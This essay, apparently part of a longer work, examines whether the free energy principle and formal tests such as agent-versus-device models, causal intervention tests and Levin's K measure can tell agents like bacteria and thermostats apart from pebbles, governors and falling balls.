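| Guess about next door | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Always its usual temperature | 0.68 |
| Half the wall's temperature | 0.50 |
| Double this room's expected temperature | 0.50 |
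| Double this room's actual temperature | 2.50 |

Guessing twice this room's actual temperature gives more than three times the error of ignoring the room, because doubling the temperature also doubles the room's own fluctuations. The best guess that uses only the actual temperature is one sixth of it, and its error of 0.67 is only slightly lower than the error from always guessing the usual temperature.

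In Friston's original version, from 2013, the belief depended on the actual internal state, and the internal state descended the free energy at the rate given by Γ and Q. Biehl and colleagues show that for some systems no belief makes this true, and that for others, such as the rooms, a belief can satisfy the equations while being arbitrarily wrong. If the belief is centred on double this room's temperature, the slope of the free energy is five times as steep as the slope of the surprisal, so the equation would require the room to return to b/4 five times as fast as it does. The equation for this room holds only if the centre of the belief doesn't depend on the room's temperature. A permanent belief that next door is 10 degrees warmer than usual would satisfy the equation, and so would a permanent belief that next door is at 1,000 degrees.

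Friston and colleagues reply that a constant gap between free energy and surprisal doesn't matter, because the two still have the same slopes. They are right about the motion, but the room's belief was supposed to show that it infers the temperature next door. If that belief is fixed at 1,000 degrees, the room isn't inferring anything.

They also point out that the theory now uses the expected internal state, so the counterexamples do not apply to it. Biehl and colleagues agree that this is a different proposal, but they worry that the expected internal state depends only on the blanket. In the example of the rooms, it is b/4, so it can't carry more information about the room next door than the wall does. It is unclear why the belief should belong to the room rather than to the wall.

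Friston and colleagues accept that the inference appears only on average. They compare this with neuroscience, where researchers average a brain's responses to many stimuli to measure them. The comparison is fair if actual internal states stay close to their expected values. Other things being equal, doubling this room's actual temperature would give better estimates than always guessing the usual temperature if the room typically stayed within about 0.2 degrees of its expected temperature, rather than 0.7 as it does now. Large systems may often be this steady because the noise in their many parts partly cancels, but having a Markov blanket doesn't guarantee it.

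### An average flow and a changing average

Inference normally improves a belief over time in response to evidence. Aguilera and colleagues argue that, in describing this process, the derivation confuses the average rate at which a state changes with the rate at which its average changes.

Suppose the unheated wall is 1 degree warmer than usual. The room next door is then at 0.5 degrees on average, and its average rate of change, −2η + b, is zero. But the wall is cooling at nearly 1.4 degrees an hour on average, so the expected temperature next door is falling by about 0.7 degrees an hour. The derivation connects free energy with the average flow, which is zero, and not with this fall in the expected temperature.

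This room's average flow is zero too. Its expected temperature already minimizes free energy for the wall's current state, so it changes only because the wall's temperature changes. An individual room's temperature does drift back to the expected value after a disturbance, but a good belief is tied to the expected temperature, not the actual one.

Aguilera and colleagues simulate the difference in systems with two external states, two internal states, one sensory state and one active state, with random couplings of plus or minus 0.1. A variable that follows the average flow drifts away from the true expected state. It still drifts away with a different arrangement of couplings and a hundredth of the noise. In another of their examples, the system spirals in towards its resting point while the average flow points away from it.

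*Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima* (Ramstead and Sakthivadivel, 2022) acknowledges that earlier papers described the flow of the most likely state ambiguously. Ramstead and Sakthivadivel also think Aguilera and colleagues misinterpret surprisal and free energy, especially the gradients and minima of these quantities. Some of the disagreement may therefore be about what the theory claims. But if it claims only that expected states sit at a minimum, the rooms satisfy it without any process that works out what is next door.

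### Is this more than correlation?

The map from inside to outside doesn't require a blanket. Aguilera and colleagues show that in linear systems it exists whenever the relevant correlations are strong and varied enough to be inverted. When c is 1, the heated wall is not a blanket, but each room's expected temperature is half the wall's, so we could still read the temperature next door from the expected temperature here.

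The map also works in reverse. Halving the expected temperature next door gives the expected temperature of this room, so if this room infers the state of the next one, the next one also infers the state of this room. Friston's terms "internal" and "external" would swap. When a person estimates the temperature of a room, we don't normally think the room is also estimating something about the person.

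Friston and colleagues use a mercury thermometer as an example. The surrounding temperature is the external state, the temperature of the mercury in the bulb is the sensory state, the volume of the mercury is the active state, and the height of the column is the internal state. We can describe the thermometer as a physical system responding to forces or as something that infers the surrounding temperature. The second description is natural because people build and read thermometers to measure temperature. If nobody reads it, the height of the column still correlates with the temperature, but it is unclear what calling this an inference adds.

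An inference can be mistaken, but in the exact version of the theory, Friston and colleagues define the belief as the true distribution of external states given the sensory states, so it cannot be wrong. The approximate version allows errors, but someone has to choose the form of the belief, and Friston and colleagues concede that the gap between free energy and surprisal may not stay constant.

Some defenders of the free energy principle don't regard its generality as a weakness. Friston and colleagues call it "(almost) tautological" and compare it to the principle of least action, which also can't be falsified until someone specifies a system. *The myth of the Bayesian brain* presents the dispute as an invented dialogue, in which a critic says that the idea loses its empirical content if everything performs Bayesian inference, and a theorist defends its universality. The critic has a point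 about agency, because we can't write down a system's surprisal without its steady-state density, which its laws of motion determine. Redescribing the flow as a descent on free energy therefore adds no information about the motion beyond those laws, just as the squared residual added none about the cooling coffee.

The methods can still be useful. An engineer can begin with a model of the world and build a machine that minimises free energy under that model. A scientist can propose such a model for a brain and test its predictions. Biehl and colleagues dispute the attempt to derive free-energy-minimising agents from random dynamics and a blanket, but they say their objections do not affect work that assumes such an agent from the start.

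The thermostat that learns how long a house takes to warm up uses its estimate to time the boiler, so a wrong estimate would make it start the boiler at the wrong time. The bare room responds directly to the wall's temperature, and the estimate of the temperature next door exists only in our description.

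## Which systems does the free energy principle count as agents?

*Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2022) sorts things into classes and uses the language of agency for only one of them. It uses a version of the free energy principle that gives probabilities to whole paths instead of states. This version doesn't assume a steady state, so it avoids part of Kathryn Nave's objection about tadpoles, but it does assume that the law of motion stays the same over the period in question.

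### The most probable path

Suppose a single quantity x changes at the rate ẋ = f(x) + ω, where the noise ω has variance 2Γ. Apart from a constant, the path surprisal over a time T is

A = ∫ [ (ẋ − f(x))²/4Γ + ½f′(x) ] dt, from 0 to T

Any single path has probability zero, so A compares the chances of staying close to different paths. The first term measures how hard the noise must push x off the course that f sets. The second favours regions where neighbouring paths converge.

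The first term is the squared residual divided by 4Γ. For the cooling cup of coffee, the squared residual was 0 along the usual curve and about 13 for cooling to the same temperature at a steady rate. The second term is the same for both paths, because f′ is −0.1 everywhere. The steady path is therefore about one twenty-sixth as probable as the curve if Γ is 1 squared degree per minute, and less probable by a factor of about 10¹⁴ if Γ is 0.1.

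As the noise vanishes, the first term dominates the second, and the most probable path is the solution of ẋ = f(x). We build the surprisal from f, so every law of this form has a path of least surprisal. Even Douglas's equations, which have no Lagrangian, have a path surprisal once we treat the velocities as separate variables and add noise. The mass on a spring follows its path of least surprisal for any length of time, though its mechanical action stops being a minimum after half an oscillation.

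Friston and colleagues call the integrand a Lagrangian and their result a principle of least action. Physicists who study random motion also use these terms, but here "least action" means only that a thing follows its own law of motion when nothing random disturbs it.

### From inert to strange

In the paper a thing of any size is a "particle". It has internal states behind a Markov blanket, and its most probable internal path has to correspond to a probability distribution over the paths outside. Friston and colleagues conjecture that this correspondence usually exists, because paths can vary in infinitely many ways, but they don't prove it for any particular thing. They then add conditions to define the classes:

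| Class | Defining property |
|---|---|
| Inert | It has no active states, so nothing inside it affects its blanket |
| Active | It has active states |
| Conservative | It is active, and noise has almost no effect on its own states |
| Strange | It is conservative, and its active states do not directly influence its internal states |

"Conservative" here means free of noise, not energy-conserving. A marble sinking through honey loses energy all the way down, but random disturbances barely alter its path. Friston and colleagues suggest that everything large may be conservative, because the noise in its many parts averages out.

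They think the definition of active particles rules out panpsychism, the view that mind is everywhere, because claims about inference can only concern things whose insides affect something we can observe. We will never know whether the inside of an inert thing, such as a black hole, minimises free energy. This makes panpsychism untestable for inert things but doesn't show that it is false.

Agency enters with strange particles. Consider a heating controller that reads a thermometer and opens a gas valve, with no wire leading back from the valve. When the valve opens, the inside of the controller changes only later, as the thermometer warms up. Sunshine through the window affects it in the same way. The valve and the sun are both hidden causes of the thermometer's reading, so the belief that we assign to the internal path covers both:

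q(η, a) = p(η, a | s)

Here η is the path of the external states, a the path of the active states and s the path of the sensory states. Friston and colleagues conclude that a strange particle looks as if it infers its own actions and then carries them out. In their example, a fish appears to an observer to be searching for food, but in the beliefs that the theory attributes to the fish, the water happens to carry it in a way that brings food to its mouth.

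A strange particle has no noise of its own, so the thermometer's history and the controller's starting state determine exactly when the valve was open. The belief about the valve is certain because the controller follows a fixed rule. Forming that belief therefore requires no inference, although it seems to.

A system's class also depends on how we list its parts. Suppose an engineer adds a wire that reports the valve's position to the controller. The controller is no longer strange if we treat the wire as a direct influence, but remains strange if we count the end of the wire as another sensory state.

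### What does expected free energy add?

A planner has to choose between actions before seeing their results. Active inference handles this with expected free energy, which scores a policy, meaning a sequence of actions. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, give the score of a policy π at one future time as approximately

G(π) = E[−ln p̃(o)] − E[ D( q(x|o) ‖ q(x|π) ) ]

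Here o is an observation, x is a hidden state of the world, q gives the planner's beliefs, and p̃ is the distribution of observations that the planner prefers. E averages over what the planner expects under the policy, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The first term represents the goal and is low when the policy is likely to bring preferred observations. The second is the expected information gain, which is how far the planner expects the observation to move its beliefs. The planner adds up G over future times and favours the policies with the lowest totals.

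Suppose a heron is choosing where to fish, and its preferences assign a probability of 0.9 to a catch and 0.1 to no catch. It has an even chance of a catch at its usual pool. It has never tried the other pools, each of which is equally likely to be good or poor.

| Pool | Overall chance of a catch | Goal term | Information gain | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual pool | 50% | 1.204 | 0 | 1.204 |
| New pool, with a 90% chance if good and 10% if poor | 50% | 1.204 | 0.368 | 0.836 |
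| New pool, with a 70% chance if good and 10% if poor | 40% | 1.424 | 0.205 | 1.219 |

The heron chooses the first new pool over its usual one because it would learn something there, although the chance of a fish is the same at both. It narrowly prefers its usual pool to the second new one.

Supporters of active inference had argued that planning follows from the free energy principle. They reasoned that if agents minimise variational free energy now, they can only act to minimise it in the future too, and since the future is uncertain, they minimise its expected value. Millidge and colleagues show that this argument doesn't lead to G. The quantity they consider the natural extension of variational free energy into the future equals G plus the information gain. For the heron, this quantity is 1.204 at both the usual pool and the first new one, so a heron that minimised it would have no reason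 to explore.

They also argue that the extension discourages exploration, because variational free energy includes a penalty for beliefs that move far from their starting point. Curiosity comes from subtracting the information gain, which minimising free energy doesn't by itself require. Their proposed alternative, based on the divergence between the futures an agent predicts and the futures it wants, keeps the curiosity. Their analysis uses discrete time steps, and they acknowledge that the conclusions might differ in continuous time.

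Friston and colleagues later derived expected free energy in another way. They start with the surprisal of a particle's own behaviour, that is, the path α of its active and internal states. This equals the expected free energy plus two averages:

surprisal of α = G(α) + E[surprisal of α given η and s] − E[surprisal of s given η and α]

The two averages depend on the noise in the particle's behaviour and in its senses. As this noise vanishes, both approach the same constant and cancel. The surprisal of a conservative particle's path therefore equals its expected free energy, G, so its most probable path has the lowest G.

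This partly answers Millidge and colleagues, because the information gain is now derived. But the preferred sensations in this version are just the ones the particle usually has, so a stone that is always under water counts as "preferring" to be wet. The equality also concerns which paths are probable, and the derivation doesn't require the particle to compare policies.

Friston and colleagues acknowledge that the lack of noise also reduces the information gain to a measure of how varied the particle's sensations are, given its behaviour, which might make it seem trivial. They suggest that a particle with noisy senses could still count as conservative if we treat the noise as fast external states. But then whether a particle is conservative depends partly on which side of the boundary we put the noise.

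Planning also requires a model of what each policy would lead to, preferences that need not match what usually happens, and a process that compares the policies. Friston and colleagues demonstrate this in a simulation of eye movements. Their program had to decide whether a picture showed an upright, inverted or rotated face, and it had no preferences about what it saw. It made eight eye movements, choosing each to minimise expected free energy. Its confidence increased as it went on, and it avoided returning to places it had just looked at. The program passes the model test because it calculates what it would learn from looking somewhere before it looks there.

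### A pebble, a steam governor and a bacterium

*Between pebbles and organisms* (van Es and Kirchhoff, 2021) argues that the free energy principle seems to apply even to a pebble, which ought to be a clear example of something that isn't an agent. The molecules at the pebble's surface can be its sensory states, those just beneath its active states, and the rest its internal states. A warm pebble in a cold stream affects the water by giving off heat, so it isn't inert by the 2022 definition.

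In 2019 Friston had instead distinguished things by how much their internal states vary. A pebble might well be inert by that measure. Van Es and Kirchhoff reply that a shingle beach has much more varied internal states than a pebble, and that a large enough collection of lifeless parts might vary as much as a single bacterium. Living and lifeless things would then differ only in degree by this measure.

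A pebble is large, so it is probably also conservative. It isn't strange, because the layer just beneath its surface exchanges heat directly with the middle. But by the standard of Friston and colleagues, a pebble cooling in a stream still looks purposeful. They say that conservative particles already look as if they have a purpose, seeking preferred sensations and information about what causes those sensations.

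*Representation in Dynamical Systems* (2021) explains how James Watt's governor keeps a steam engine running at a steady speed. The engine turns a vertical spindle with two metal balls attached. If the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and a linkage closes the steam valve, which slows the engine. The philosopher Tim van Gelder used the governor in 1995 as an example of a system that works without representing anything.

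In 2020, Manuel Baltieri, Christopher Buckley and Jelle Bruineberg described the governor in terms of active inference. To fit it into the later classification, we can take the spindle's speed as the sensory state, the angle of the arms that hold the balls as the internal state and the valve as the active state. The valve affects the arms only by changing the engine's speed, so the governor is a strange particle. In a real governor, friction in the valve also makes the linkage push back on the arms a little. If we include that force, the governor is no longer a strange particle and so no longer counts as an agent.

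*A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (2022) draws a better distinction, between being a model of the environment and having one. An observer can describe the governor as performing inference, but it is best to think of it as being a model. The hypothesis that a system has a model is justified if it leads to new, testable predictions. The thermostat that learns how long a house takes to warm up meets this standard. If the owners insulate the loft, we can predict that the thermostat will start the boiler too early for the first few days. Supposing that the governor has a model gives us no predictions beyond those we can make from its mechanics.

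A bacterium's receptors are its sensory states, and its flagella are its active states. But the motors that turn its flagella switch direction at random moments, and collisions with water molecules keep turning it off course. With this much noise, the bacterium isn't conservative, so it can't be strange either. Friston and colleagues allow a path of least surprisal to describe average behaviour, so we could perhaps call the average of many bacteria strange.

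| | Active states | Affected by noise | Class in the 2022 paper | Maintains itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pebble | Layer beneath the surface | Very little | Conservative | No |
| Governor | Steam valve | Very little | Strange, if we ignore the force from the valve | No |
| Bacterium | Flagella | A lot | Active, or perhaps strange on average | Yes |

If strange particles are the ones that look like agents, an eighteenth-century engine governor has a better claim to agency than a single bacterium. Friston and colleagues distinguish strange particles by how far into the future their models extend. They describe the movement of cells towards chemicals as a largely reflexive response over a short time, and curiosity as a sign of a longer horizon. But this is a difference in the models we assign to the particles, and it doesn't separate the governor from the bacterium, since both respond to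 what is happening now.

### Does autonomy come from the principle?

Van Es and Kirchhoff propose that autonomy distinguishes organisms from pebbles. Like Barandiaran and colleagues, they look for a network of processes that sustain each other, directly or indirectly, and would stop without this support. They call such processes precarious.

A cell has a network of this kind. Its metabolism builds its membrane, the membrane lets it control what passes in and out, and the nutrients it takes in keep the metabolism going. A river carries a pebble along, and other stones wear the pebble down as it travels. The wear doesn't keep the river flowing or the pebble moving, so there is no loop. The governor doesn't have this kind of network either, because its balls restrain the steam and the engine would run without them.

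These conditions may still be too weak, since a candle flame seems to meet them. Heat turns wax into vapour, the vapour burns and the burning produces more heat. Each process enables the next, and each would stop without the one before. Kirchhoff and others had earlier emphasised that living things adjust their exchanges with their surroundings, as in the definition from Barandiaran and colleagues. Van Es and Kirchhoff treat this ability as optional for an autonomous system. The flame suggests that autonomy should require it, since a flame doesn't move towards fresh wax when its own runs low.

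Attempts to express autonomy in terms of Markov blankets and free energy have had mixed success. A cell and each of its parts have a Markov blanket, but so do a beach and each of its pebbles. The theory can also describe parts that influence each other, but influencing something is different from enabling it. One process may enable another without getting anything back directly, and mutual influence may be harmful.

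Precariousness is even harder to reconcile with the free energy principle. An organism needs constant exchange with its surroundings to stay as it is, which fits the principle's account of a whole system. But under the principle, if one process inside the organism stops, the processes that rely on it receive very improbable inputs and should stop in turn, until the whole network has collapsed. Real organisms can survive the loss of a process when another does the same job.

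Van Es and Kirchhoff conclude that the free energy principle can capture a limited version of autonomy, and they hope that simulations will improve on it. They distinguished the cell from the pebble by tracing which processes keep others going, and only then looked for a way to express that difference in terms of free energy. So autonomy is an addition to the principle. This is clearer in the path-based version, which drops the steady state, the part of the theory that came closest to requiring a system to maintain itself.

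### Method or doctrine?

Friston often presents the principle as a method. In the Thoughtforms Life Podcast's *Discussion with Tim Jackson, Karl Friston, and Chris Fields*, he says that it is there for people to use and contains no teleology, though it lets them tell a story about purposes. For example, a researcher can give a depressed patient a series of choices, assume that the patient chooses according to some model, and adjust the model's prior beliefs until it reproduces the choices. Friston doesn't think anyone has done this for a cell yet, though it should be possible.

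Possati (2026), in *Design, Cups, and Blankets*, also calls the principle "a descriptive equivalence: an as-if formulation". He uses it to design products, with an algorithm that treats the surface of a cup as a Markov blanket and searches for a boundary that fits the physical data and meets the designer's requirements. If the data are completely uninformative, the requirements alone determine the kind of boundary. This is reasonable for a design method, but a boundary that depends on the designer's requirements is not a discovery about the cup.

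Friston and colleagues acknowledge a limit to the method. According to the complete class theorem, for any behaviour and any preferences there are prior beliefs that make the behaviour optimal. A researcher therefore can't infer both a patient's beliefs and preferences from the patient's choices alone, and needs other evidence to fix one of them. The theorem is a bigger problem for the principle as a doctrine, because if a successful fit were enough to show that something has beliefs and preferences, a pebble would have them too.

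Friston and colleagues say that we can never observe internal states, so we can only say that a thing "looks as if" it makes inferences. "Never" is too strong, since they mention brain imaging and post-mortem studies as ways to observe internal states, and we can also watch the arms of a governor. Their caution contrasts with the quotations that open their sections, in which J. B. S. Haldane expects to find rudiments of life or mind throughout the universe and David Bohm suggests that particles have a rudimentary consciousness.

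Others, such as the biologist Tim Jackson in the podcast, argue for a realist interpretation, in which the principle describes what things are. Jackson thinks that if the principle describes organisms well, it should help explain how they came to be as they are, and he asks where the states that a system tends to occupy come from. Friston answers that slower processes, such as evolution, shape those states and also minimise free energy. But to explain why a fish has gills and a bird has lungs, a biologist still has to study their evolution, because the principle applies equally to both.

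Chris Fields counts even quarks and protons among active inference agents. In his example, a proton lowers its free energy by capturing an electron to form a hydrogen atom. Fields also warns against taking models literally, so he may not mean that particles are literally agents. If he is right, the free energy principle counts almost every physical system as an agent.

The example doesn't establish this, because it conflates two kinds of energy. When a proton captures an electron, the pair loses 13.6 electronvolts of physical energy. Variational free energy depends instead on which states are probable. In the core of the Sun, heat keeps nearly all the protons and electrons apart. A bound pair there would still have less physical energy than a separated pair, but it would be less probable.

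## Is agency a fact about a system or about how we describe it?

Whatever a system does, we can find a goal that fits it. If we assign a utility of 1 to doing exactly what the system does and 0 to doing anything else, the system maximises its utility. The AI researcher Rohin Shah made this point in 2018 with the example of a robot that only twitches. A utility function over whole histories of the universe can rank the histories in which the robot twitches above all the others. In much the same way, we could describe a cooling cup of coffee as minimising the squared residual.

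This is the triviality problem, and it means that a fitting goal can't be enough for agency.

### Why simplicity doesn't settle the goal

An obvious remedy is to accept only simple goals. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that this isn't enough if a system can be bad at pursuing its goals. They divide a person's behaviour into a reward function, which scores each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour, mistakes included. An observer sees only the combined result, and any reward function fits any behaviour if we pair it with the right planner. Take a chess player who usually loses:

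| What the player wants | How the player chooses moves |
|---|---|
| To win | Badly |
| To lose | As a bad player who wanted to win would |
| To make exactly these moves | By taking the highest immediate reward |
| Nothing | By making these moves whatever the reward |

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes something. A planner and a reward together generate the behaviour, so a description of the pair can't be much shorter than a description of the behaviour alone. The pairs in the last two rows need a description of the behaviour and a few extra lines of code, so they are about as simple as any pair can be. The pair in the second row is about as simple as the one in the first. A realistic account, in which the player wants to win but misjudges endgames and tires after three hours, is probably longer than either of the last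 two. A preference for simplicity therefore favours the trivial answers.

A program's length depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the realistic account is shortest. The result therefore holds only for "reasonable" languages, which nobody has defined precisely. Even so, the observer needs an assumption about the planner or the reward that doesn't come from watching the player. The ball's path likewise fits both a goal of least action that it always achieves and a goal of greatest action that it always fails to achieve.

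### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett offered a test that doesn't require finding a system's one true goal. He distinguishes several strategies for predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, we use the laws of physics and what we know about how the thing is built. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want, and predict that it will act accordingly.

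The intentional stance is worth adopting only if it predicts something that a simpler description misses. In his essay "True Believers", Dennett imagines a lectern that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. This description correctly predicts that the lectern will stay where it is, but we already knew that it would.

Treating people as agents clearly helps us predict what they will do. If a friend promises to come at seven, we can predict a knock on the door at about seven, which none of us could work out from the friend's molecules. Dennett also imagines Martians who could predict every movement from the molecules, including those that lead to a purchase of shares. They would still miss that many other movements of fingers or vocal cords would have placed the same order. That is a fact about the stock market, so although Dennett's test depends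 on an observer's strategy, whether the strategy works does not depend on the observer's wishes.

Levin's test is whether goal-based tools help an engineer predict and control a system, so it depends more on the observer. *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, by Chis-Ciure and Levin, cites Dennett in support of this view and adds that several observers can usefully interpret the same events in different ways. It counts discovery as success, along with prediction and control.

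Experiments on flatworms show how describing a system in terms of goals can help people control it. A flatworm cut into pieces normally regrows one head per piece. Researchers used a drug to change the pattern of voltages across the tissues of a one-headed worm. The worm still looked normal, but when they cut it, the middle piece grew two heads, and its descendants kept doing so after later cuts. Chis-Ciure and Levin describe the voltage pattern as a memory of the body the cells should build. This description identifies what to change to get a different result, whereas attributing a goal to a bowling ball does not.

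Discovery is a weaker criterion than prediction or control, because a mistaken idea can lead to a true one. For example, Maupertuis's teleology may have helped people to find the least-action principle. Levin also says that recognising intelligence tests the observer's own intelligence, so we may not be intelligent enough to recognise what a ball wants. That is a reason not to be certain that the ball wants nothing, but the same argument applies equally to the lectern.

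### Agent models against device models

Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn Dennett's comparison into a calculation. They consider a system that receives an input and produces an output at each step. A device model says directly which output follows which input. An agent model specifies a goal and predicts the outputs that would achieve it, with some rate of error. The probability that the agent models give to the observed behaviour, averaged over all of them, is M_g, and M_d is the same for the device models. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule gives

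P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

The test blocks the trivial goal that lists every move, because such a goal needs a long description and longer descriptions start with a lower probability. A goal's description has to be shorter than the behaviour it explains.

Orseau and colleagues try this on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The device models predict the triangle's next move from the cell in front of it and its last move, and the agent models predict it from a goal of reaching one of the balloons. In the table, a lower score means a better prediction.

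| What the triangle does | Device score | Agent score | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Over 200 million to 1 for a device |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | About 940 to 1 for an agent |
| Takes 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | 83.5 | 72.0 | About 98,000 to 1 for an agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | About 12 to 1 for a device |

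(Each score is the negative natural logarithm of the behaviour's probability.)

The odds compare only two kinds of model, so they can favor one even when both fit badly. In the last row, the triangle is "probably a device" only because the test has no third option. Guessing each random move with a probability of one in four would score 138.6, which is better than either kind of model.

The verdict also depends on which kinds of agent the observer considers possible. In another run, the triangle heads for one balloon, turns away before reaching it and goes to a different one. If the observer assumes that agents can change their goals, the odds are about 10¹⁵ to 1 in favour of an agent, but if the observer assumes they can't, the same path favours a device by about 10¹² to 1.

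Something similar happens with the device models. If they include every computer program, some contain a planner and can imitate any agent, so the agent models' advantage can never be much more than the length of that planner. Penalizing the programs for computing time fixes this, but if the agent models' planning isn't penalized too, everything may look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest offsetting this with a heavier penalty on complicated goals, such as counting each goal's length twice. This is reasonable, but they chose the penalty to get sensible verdicts, so the verdicts can't be evidence for it.

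A related measure, from *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024), scores a system's degree of goal-directedness by how much better a goal predicts its behaviour than random guessing does. Suppose a mouse can go left or right, and cheese is on one side. If the mouse always goes towards the cheese, it scores 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2. If it does so 80% of the time, it scores 0.19, and if it chooses at random, it scores 0. A system always scores 0 for a goal it can't affect. But a mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69 for the goal of getting it, because the measure doesn't distinguish pursuing a goal from avoiding it. MacDermott and colleagues note that a change of sign could separate the two cases.

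### Beliefs that have to change with the evidence

These measures are mostly based on externally observed behaviour. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, also use the system's internal state. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the agent can't see the full state of the world.) Biehl and Virgo assign each internal state a set of beliefs about the outside, and require these beliefs to be updated by Bayes' theorem when an input arrives. The system's actions must also be the best ones given those beliefs.

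This rules out many interpretations. If a doorbell's internal state is the same before and after someone presses it, we have to give it the same beliefs both times, so we can't say it has learned that someone is at the door. But consistency doesn't rule out every trivial interpretation. We could say that a rock believes the number of stars is even. Nothing that happens to the rock is evidence about this, so its belief never needs to change, and sitting still is its best action because it is the only one available. To exclude the rock, we still need something like Dennett's requirement that the interpretation be useful. Simon McGregor, Nathaniel Virgo and others have continued this work in *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024), which attributes goals and beliefs to systems that behave partly at random, and in its sequel, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025).

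### Changing what an action leads to

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes that an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world in a different way. The paper contrasts this with a rock that is the right size to block a pipe. The rock's behaviour fits the goal of stopping the water, but the rock would sit there just the same if the pipe were wider. We can't tell whether a system would change its policy just by watching it, so the paper's test requires experiments.

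In their example, a mouse stands on ice between two squares. It has a 0.75 probability of reaching the side it chooses, and otherwise it slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 0.9. Choosing right therefore gets the cheese 70% of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1), and choosing left gets it 30% of the time. If someone changes the ice so that the mouse slips three times out of four, choosing left gives the 70% chance. Given enough trials to notice the change, a mouse that wants the cheese will switch to the left, but one with a fixed habit of going right won't.

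A second experiment tests whether the mouse changed its behavior because of the consequences. If it did, moving the cheese should make no difference to its choices once they no longer affect anything. Kenton and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a series of such experiments correctly identifies which variables are decisions and which are goals. One assumption is that agents always respond in the best way to a change they know about, which real mice don't always do.

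The results depend on which variables the experimenter includes. If the model leaves out the real decision, the effects of that decision can look like decisions themselves. MacDermott and colleagues add that someone has to label by hand which variables describe events and which describe the rules connecting them, and that the test gives only a yes or a no.

### A falling ball and a thermostat

The comparison of agent and device models and the test of changed consequences can both be tried on the ball and the thermostat.

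A ball thrown upwards rises before it falls, so the goal of reaching the ground as soon as possible doesn't predict its motion. Orseau and colleagues similarly say that wanting to reach the ground doesn't explain why a falling stone follows a parabola, whereas Newton's laws do. The goal of making its action stationary predicts the same motion as Newton's laws, so no observation of the ball can favour either description. Which description we prefer then depends only on the odds we started with and the length of each description, so preferring the one with a goal is no evidence that the ball is an agent.

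The thermostat is a closer case. Orseau and colleagues note that "switch on when it's cold" and "keep the room near the setting" are about equally simple. Suppose the thermostat finds the room too cold ten times and too warm ten times, and switches the heating correctly every time. Under their formulas, a device model that learns a separate response to each reading gives this record a probability of 1/11 × 1/11, or 1/121. If the agent models allow four goals (keeping the room near the setting, far from the setting, as warm as possible or as cold as possible), they give the record a probability of about 1/42. The probability that the thermostat is an agent is then 74%. If we add eight more goals that fit the record badly, it falls to 49%.

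Half of the agent models' score comes from pairing the goal of keeping the room *far* from the setting with an error rate near 100%. This is a simpler version of the chess player who wants to lose. A longer record would favour the agent models, because they have one error rate to fit and the device model has two.

The test of changed consequences gives a clearer answer. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, an existing thermostat will switch the cooler on when the room is cold and make the room colder, so it isn't an agent by this test. But its designers would have wired it differently if they had known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. The thermostat that learns how long the house takes to warm up seems to pass by itself, at least for small changes, because it will start the heating earlier if the boiler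 becomes weaker.

The ball fails this test. If we put a trampoline or a pit where it is going to land, it would still fall in the same way until it got there. Stronger gravity would change its path, but by changing what moves the ball rather than what its motion leads to. The ball and the thrower together pass, like the thermostat and its designers, because someone who wants to hit a target will throw differently when the target moves.

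| | Agent or device model | Changed consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Ball | Device, or no evidence either way if the goal restates the law | Fails |
| Ordinary thermostat | Close to even | Fails alone, passes with its designers |

The ordinary thermostat passed the convergence test because it corrects for an open window, but it fails here because its rule for correcting errors is fixed.

### How much better than chance?

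Chis-Ciure and Levin propose a number for intelligence, which they define as efficiency in searching for a goal:

K = log₁₀(τ_blind / τ_agent)

Here τ_agent is the amount of resources the system uses to reach its goal, and τ_blind is the amount a random walk would use. A system with K = 2 is therefore a hundred times more efficient than a random walk.

Their simpler example is an amoeba that follows a chemical trail to food 100 micrometres away in about 100 seconds. Without a trail, an amoeba wanders, spreading over 30 to 40 square micrometres a minute. Dividing the square of the distance by this rate gives a blind search time of 15,000 to 20,000 seconds. Following the trail is 150 to 200 times faster, so K is between 2.2 and 2.3. A different standard formula for the random walk halves the blind search time and lowers K to between 1.9 and 2.0.

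The same formula gives an oddly high score to a marble sinking in honey. A marble 2 cm across takes about 4 seconds to sink 10 cm. Random jostling by molecules alone would take about 140 billion years to move it that far. K is therefore about 18, far higher than the amoeba's score and close to the 21 that Chis-Ciure and Levin calculate for flatworms regrowing their heads in a toxic solution.

They could object that the comparison is unfair. They say that K is only as good as the random walk used for comparison, which must face the same constraints and costs as the system. If gravity is one of the constraints, a marble moving at random would sink too, and K would be zero. That seems the right way to treat the marble, but it requires us to decide, before calculating K, that gravity belongs to the marble's surroundings while the response to the chemical belongs to the amoeba. So we can use K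 to compare how well two agents search, but not to show that something is an agent.

### Does every answer depend on a choice of frame?

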